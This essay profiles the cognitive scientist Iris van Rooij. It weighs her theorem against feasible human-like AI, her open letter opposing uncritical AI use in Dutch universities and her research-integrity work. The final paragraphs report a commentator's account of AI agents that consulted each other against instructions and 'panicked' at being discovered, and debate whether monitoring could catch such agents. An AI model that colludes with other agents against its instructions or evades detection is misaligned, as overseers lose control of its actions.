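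According to the paper, existing systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard. That is hard to believe, judging by ordinary tests. A language model continues a sentence as a person might far more often than randomly chosen words would, and the standard requires little more than that. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a test covers only a few fairly simple situations, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. If so, the theorem doesn't predict how a particular system will do on a particular test.

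Van Rooij and her co-authors also write that AI will remain wrong in "exponentially many situations". This may be true but mean very little. If each situation is described by 100 binary symbols, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, and a program that is right in 99 per cent of them is still wrong in about 10²⁸.

The better evidence for calling the systems decoys comes from studies that van Rooij and colleagues cite, in which neural networks for vision or speech looked human-like at first but failed stricter tests. These results do not depend on the theorem, but each new system has to be tested again. The paper makes fair testing harder because it attributes any appearance of strong human likeness to a lack of critical testing, which would mean that no test result could count against the claim.

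In a 2024 Radboud University press release, van Rooij called creating AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". The paper argues only that nobody can build such a system in practice, and accepts that one is possible in principle.

The last conclusion, that AI should go back to being a tool for theories of the mind, hardly depends on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reject what they call "makeism", the belief that scientists can build a mind and that doing so would be enough to explain it. Their best argument against the second part uses the example of sorting a list. Many different procedures can do this, and a brain, a computer or a system of water pipes could carry them out, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which procedure produced it. In the same way, a program that behaved exactly like a person might work differently inside. This would matter more if engineers succeeded in building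 one, because more people would be tempted to treat the program as an explanation.

They want to use AI to help state theories precisely and work out what follows from them. For example, a simulation can show that a proposed mechanism could produce some behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the brain uses that mechanism.

### What AI could do in 2026

By June 2026, AI had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős on the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

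A single success like this can't refute the Ingenia Theorem, which is about all distributions. Settling an open problem also isn't an example of copying human behaviour, because no human had done it before. It doesn't show that the AI thinks like a mathematician either, since a process very unlike human thought can produce a correct proof. The system may therefore still be a decoy in the paper's sense.

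The result does count against the way the paper treats "human-like" and "human-level" as nearly the same thing. A machine can match or surpass people at a task without resembling them, as chess programs have done for decades. Most people who are worried or excited about AGI care about what it could do. The paper also lists reasoning and problem-solving among the abilities that machine learning can't feasibly reproduce, and says that performance can't scale up to situations of human-level complexity. If this is a claim about ability, it now looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

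Even if someone repaired the theorem, it would put no limit on this kind of ability, because Ingenia learns only from examples of what people do. Engineers can also train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward it for finding solutions that appear in no human data.

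## How did she become a public critic of AI, and what does she ask for?

Van Rooij criticised the way psychologists do research well before most people had used a chatbot, complaining that they pile up experimental results without explaining them. She later saw a similar habit in machine learning, where researchers can mistake a system that predicts well for an explanation.

### Effects without theory

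In the 2010s psychologists set out to reform their field, because many published results had failed to hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. Van Rooij thought the reformers had concentrated on experiments and statistics and neglected theory, according to *Tools for Theory*, NIAS's description of her project as a Lorentz fellow. One popular reform was preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a hypothesis and an analysis before they collect data. In 2019 she published *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration*. Researchers can register and analyse a study flawlessly and still learn only that an effect is real, without learning why it occurs.

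She blamed the shortage of formal theories partly on unfamiliarity with the methods in areas such as social and developmental psychology. She proposed using the mathematics of computation and the philosophy of science to develop widely accessible tools for building theories. The reformers had a good reason for starting with experiments, though, because psychologists had just found out that many of their effects might not exist, and developing a theory of a nonexistent effect is wasted effort.

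In her 2021 interview with VoxWeb, van Rooij compared deriving a theory from a heap of effects to writing a novel by generating random sentences. It would take forever, and the writer might not notice when it was going well.

She made a related point about AI in the same interview, when asked why she had written on Twitter that science should explain rainbows and thunderstorms, not predict the weather. She mentioned a climate expert who had received complaints for failing to predict the recent floods. The expert had answered that models based on the past couldn't predict something new, but that scientists could still explain it. Van Rooij thought researchers overvalued prediction because it is easy. Her view undervalues prediction, since a failed prediction is one of the main ways to discover that an explanation is wrong.

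She said that much AI research is about impressive models and what they can do, whereas she asks, "What can't they do? Where do they get stuck?" When colleagues report that a system works 95 per cent of the time, she wants to know about the other 5 per cent, who she suspects are minorities. A system that learns from past hiring decisions, for example, will keep rejecting the kinds of people employers used to reject.

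She also thought some systems might be better left unbuilt. A paper from the year before had described an algorithm that judged the trustworthiness of faces much as people do. White people tend to see white faces as more trustworthy than Black ones, and van Rooij objected to the very idea that trustworthiness is visible in a face. Researchers could defend such an algorithm as a way to study prejudice, provided nobody used it to judge anyone's character. Making it match people's judgements more closely wouldn't answer her objection, because it would also copy more of their bias.

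### Plagiarism and wrong definitions

On 29 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, van Rooij published the blog post *Against automated plagiarism*. She argued that language models reuse other people's words and ideas without giving credit, so academics who use them to write are plagiarising, even if they can't tell whose work they are copying. She has kept to this view, and in November 2026 she still listed the post as a resource for researchers who want to protect their integrity.

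Plagiarism usually means taking something from an identifiable person, and most sentences that a chatbot produces don't match any single source. The charge is more convincing when it concerns ideas. Scholars have to cite a colleague who gives them an idea, but when the idea comes from a chatbot, they often can't find out whose it was. Chatbots that search the web and link to their sources make it easier to trace the facts they look up, but not what they learned in training.

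In a 2023 post about teaching, *Stop feeding the hype and start resisting*, van Rooij asked academics to be "a voice of reason" and to teach students to recognise misleading claims by technology companies.

In August 2025 she was looking up how cognitive scientists use the term "domain-general". ScienceDirect, the publisher Elsevier's platform for scientific articles, gave a definition that she thought completely wrong, with a note at the end that AI had generated it. She found more such definitions, some linked from inside published articles, and wrote to Elsevier. Her account, which the online journal LLRX reprinted as *AI slop and the destruction of knowledge* (2025), includes the whole correspondence. An employee first told her that subject experts had written the texts and that authors had consented by contract. After she sent screenshots, another employee apologised and confirmed that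 a language model had written the definition. The second employee also said that Elsevier didn't need authors' consent because publishers own the rights, and forwarded to the developers her request to remove the feature.

This is good evidence of a bad product. The people most likely to look up a definition are new to the subject and so least able to spot a wrong one, and Elsevier's own helpdesk was mistaken about where the text came from. But van Rooij went much further, telling Elsevier that language models by design cannot generate reliable text, so removing the feature was the only solution. A handful of bad definitions can't establish that. Someone would have to count how many definitions are wrong and compare them with ones that a person or another program had checked. She and her colleagues have also written that the output of AI models is at best "accidentally true". Since nobody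 gets a mathematical proof right by accident, this claim is hard to reconcile with AI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture.

### The open letter of June 2025

On 27 June 2025, Guest, van Rooij and 29 other academics published *Open Letter: Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, addressed to the Dutch universities, the universities of applied sciences and their executive boards. Van Rooij is listed second. Ronald de Haan and Mark Blokpoel, who had worked with her on intractability, also signed. By 28 September, more than 1,200 people had signed, including support staff and students, according to van Rooij (2025) in *Waardengedreven AI* ("Value-driven AI").

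They ask universities to reconsider their direct financial ties with AI companies, and make five demands:

- Resist the introduction of AI into university software, whether it comes from Microsoft, OpenAI or Apple.
- Ban AI for student assignments, as universities already ban essay mills, the companies that write students' essays for money.
- Stop normalising the hype and the industry's false claims about what its products can do.
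- Strengthen the academic freedom of staff to apply these principles in their teaching and research and on their work computers.
- Support critical thinking about AI, free from conflicts of interest through industry funding, with "reasoned resistance" always an option.

The signatories argue for the classroom ban on the grounds that academic training is meant to develop the skills for dealing with problems nobody has solved before, not to solve problems as quickly as possible. Since lecturers don't need the essays themselves, assigning them makes sense only as a way to develop such skills.

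They also state that AI use "has been shown to hinder learning", which is too strong as a general claim. Students who hand in an essay written by a chatbot have skipped the exercise and probably learn less from it. But students are still doing the work when they ask a chatbot to explain a proof for the third time or to look for flaws in a finished draft, so harm in the first case is little evidence of harm in the second.

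*Against the “Against”* (2025), a reply on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, mainly objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. Its author, who wrote it with ChatGPT's help, argues that careful use could speed up learning, sharpen critical thinking and make education fairer. Distinguishing careful from uncritical use is reasonable, but the reply doesn't show that students get these benefits.

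Some academics agree with much of the letter but don't support a ban. Willighagen (2025), a researcher in Maastricht, wanted to sign but kept getting stuck on the first paragraphs. Willighagen agrees with the spirit of the classroom ban but not its literal wording, and in *AI Technologies in Academia* praises discussions at Maastricht University about when to use AI, where the default is not to use it. The signatories think the unrestrained introduction of AI goes against the spirit of the EU's AI Act, while Willighagen thinks that, in the same spirit, researchers should use AI. Rogers (2025), in *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, doubts that bans would work or do much good on the whole, and recommends slower, deliberate use, with room for people not to use AI at all.

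A ban would be hard to enforce. When Vox, the university's magazine, surveyed students and staff in Nijmegen, most already used ChatGPT for their studies or work. In the same issue, van Rooij called the hype around ChatGPT disastrous for academic education because, she said, people switch off their brains. The signatories also write that policing cheating isn't their role, but someone would have to enforce a ban. Universities could set more exams without computers, though that wouldn't help with theses.

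### Consent and the comparison with tobacco

Eighteen authors, with Guest first and van Rooij last, set out the arguments at greater length in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, a position paper they first posted in September 2025. They argue that terms such as "generative AI" serve to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. They also want academics to reject the common assumptions that everyone has to embrace the future, that this wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that students are all cheating or all need AI.

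The authors compare AI companies with the tobacco and petroleum industries. An earlier summary on a Universiteit Leiden seminar page, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* (2026), also mentions combustion engines and social media. The comparison fits how the companies behave, such as when they fund research meant to assess their products, better than it fits the products themselves. Cigarettes have few benefits to weigh against the harm, but combustion engines have many, and most countries responded to the harm from engines by regulating fuel, exhaust and speed. Someone who accepts the comparison with engines could therefore support regulating AI but oppose banning it.

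Their complaint about consent is stronger. Chatbots arrive in software updates that nobody at the university asked for, and academics, students and support staff have had no say. The objection would be fair even if the chatbots worked perfectly, because universities handle exam results, unpublished research and personal data, and the people concerned have an interest in where these go. The usual answer is that AI is inevitable and universities must adapt or fall behind. The reply in Radboud University's announcement of the paper is that universities are not tech companies and that their role is to foster critical thinking.

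In *Waardengedreven AI*, van Rooij made the same complaint about the association of Dutch universities and two trade unions, AOb and FNV, accusing them of pushing AI into academic work thoughtlessly and without consent. She also criticised researchers who benefit from the hype but don't take responsibility for naming its harms. She considers it a form of whitewashing if they call their work value-driven.

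Her own university is not following her advice. It hosts NOLAI, the national education lab for AI. Tholen (2026), in *Hoogleraar AI uit de Verenigde Staten maakt overstap naar Radboud Universiteit*, reports that Vincent Aleven, an AI professor at Carnegie Mellon University, will join the lab in January 2027. The money for his move comes from a fund that is bringing 34 researchers to the Netherlands.

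### AI in psychological research

In their 2026 paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, van Rooij and Guest bring together van Rooij's criticisms of psychology and AI. They argue that psychology has weak theories and too little training in formal methods, and that AI researchers have a history of confusing the things they build with theories of the mind, or with minds. They fear that their colleagues are about to combine the worst of both fields. Radboud University's account of the paper describes three traps.

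The first is to treat AI systems as minds. Some psychologists hope to use language models as artificial participants, asking them the questions they would otherwise ask people. Van Rooij replies that such a system is at best a decoy, and that no amount of training will bring it close to human cognition. Her reply relies on the disputed 2024 theorem. A better argument, which doesn't need the theorem, is that psychologists can trust a model's answers to a new question only if they know that people would answer the same way, and they can only learn that by asking people. Artificial participants might still be useful for trying out a questionnaire before real participants see it, since mistakes at that stage do little harm.

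Another mistake is to treat prediction as explanation. Guest gives the example of tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. A model may likewise predict what people will say without explaining why they say it.

Galit Yovel, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, makes the best case on the other side. In *How AI can advance psychological science* (2025), Yovel is interested in experiments on AI systems that would be impossible on people. Nobody can control everything a child sees while growing up, but researchers can choose exactly which images a neural network learns from. This helps with an old question about why people process faces differently from other objects. Psychologists disagree about whether this takes specialised machinery or comes from general visual processing. Networks that learn to classify faces show the human-like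 effects, but networks that learn to classify objects don't, which Yovel takes as support for specialised machinery.

Researchers can also use AI to separate abilities that are mixed together in people. Someone who sees a famous face recognises its features and remembers facts about the person at almost the same time. Networks, however, can be trained on images alone, without the facts, or on text alone, without the visual features. By checking how much of people's behaviour and brain activity each network accounts for on its own, researchers can estimate what vision and knowledge each contribute. Yovel also values language models as measuring tools. They can turn a patient's own description of fear into numbers for analysis, so the patient doesn't have to fit the fear into a questionnaire's fixed items.

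These experiments do more than predict, because they change a possible cause and test what happens. But they don't show that the brain works like the network, since two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as van Rooij has long pointed out. Yovel acknowledges that AI and people clearly differ in some cases and that critics see the method as replacing one black box with another. Yovel expects many of the gaps to narrow as AI improves, which van Rooij would dispute. Otherwise they disagree less than the title of the 2026 paper, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, suggests. Van Rooij and Guest also see fruitful ways to combine the fields, such as studying the scope and limits of computational models of cognition, and Yovel doesn't propose replacing human participants.

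The last trap is the belief that cognitive science can be automated. Guest warns that researchers who leave theoretical work to AI may get stuck in existing theories, and that future scientists may never learn to theorize. Van Rooij partly blames the academic system, which pushes researchers to publish as many papers as possible although "good science is slow". The risk to training is plausible. The claim that AI can't contribute to new theories is less secure now that AI can settle open questions in mathematics. However, mathematicians can check a proof much more easily than psychologists can check a theory of the mind.

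### Critical AI literacy and the integrity code

Courses in AI literacy often teach people to use AI tools well. The critical AI literacy that van Rooij and Suarez promote in Nijmegen also covers whether to use them at all. It starts with the word "AI", which can mean a field of research, a kind of technology or a marketing label. Someone who hears that "AI" detects tumours may conclude that a chatbot gives good medical advice, although the two systems may have little in common.

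Van Rooij has influenced the rules more directly through the committee that revised the Netherlands Code of Conduct for Research Integrity. The 2027 edition has a new Standard 8, which requires researchers to ensure that their use of technologies is in line with the code's other principles and standards. Van Rooij argues that complying takes extra care and enough critical AI literacy now that AI is so widely available. She and Suarez planned a workshop on this for a research integrity symposium in Nijmegen on 3 December 2026.

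Standard 8 is worded much more mildly than the open letter. It doesn't mention AI, and it leaves researchers to decide whether a particular use is acceptable. One researcher can cite the standard as a reason to refuse a chatbot's summaries because she thinks they are unreliable, while another can use them, check each one against the original, and claim to comply.

Dutch experts disagree so much about AI that a code covering all Dutch research could hardly have gone further. *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Monterie, 2026) reports on a study by the Rathenau Institute, which advises on science and technology policy. The study's scenarios for 2040 range from science with very limited AI and a legal ban on irresponsible use to science organised around AI. The institute welcomes guidelines but doesn't think they are enough, because generative AI adds to the existing strain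 on careers, funding and publishing. Van Rooij pointed to the same problem in her remark about the pressure to write papers.

### Ethical use and catastrophic risk

By November 2026 van Rooij had gone beyond opposing uncritical use of AI. She told the Dutch magazine OneWorld in an interview that generative AI cannot be used ethically. The Dutch blogger Meeuwsen (2026) quotes van Rooij's reasoning, which draws on a maxim from systems theory, "The purpose of a system is what it does". Van Rooij concludes that people should judge AI companies by what they make possible, not by what they promise. Her examples are automated warfare, corporate surveillance, and sexual images of women and children that users can generate on Elon Musk's social network X.

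Meeuwsen doesn't dispute these harms but finds the comparison too easy, since AI models also help with education, science and personal development. By her own maxim, those uses are also part of what the system does. The harms may still outweigh the benefits, but the maxim doesn't settle whether they do. To show that ethical use is impossible, she would also need to show that every user shares responsibility for the harms. This is plausible for someone who pays a company that sells to armies, but less so for someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer. Her objection to how companies obtained the training data would still apply to the home user. If she is right that ethical use is impossible, no use of generative AI could comply with Standard 8, so researchers would have nothing to work out about it.

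She has said little about the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, but she has publicly doubted the most dramatic claims. In September 2026 she and ten others signed a letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland about Alexander Klöpping, a technology commentator who often appears on Dutch television. On a talk show on 10 September, Klöpping had discussed the possibility that AI will exterminate humanity and said that some scientists give a specific probability for it. The signatories assumed he meant an Anthropic employee's estimate of about 10 per cent, and wrote that nobody can ever find any basis for it.

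Klöpping had also described AI agents that consulted each other against instructions and "panicked" at the thought of being discovered, until OpenAI stopped the experiment. The signatories agreed that a hack aided by language models is serious, but they denied that it shows an AI trying to escape and asked whether the real problem was poor monitoring. They argued that agents depend on ordinary software and network connections, which people can control and shut off, that panic requires a body, and that such frightening stories crowd out more important questions about AI.

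They are right that the 10 per cent is a personal judgement, not a measurement, but people who give such figures usually have arguments for them, which the letter doesn't address. Whether an agent can feel panic also matters little for safety, since software without feelings can do a great deal of damage. Poor monitoring isn't reassuring either, because people can cut an agent's connection only if they notice in time what it is doing.
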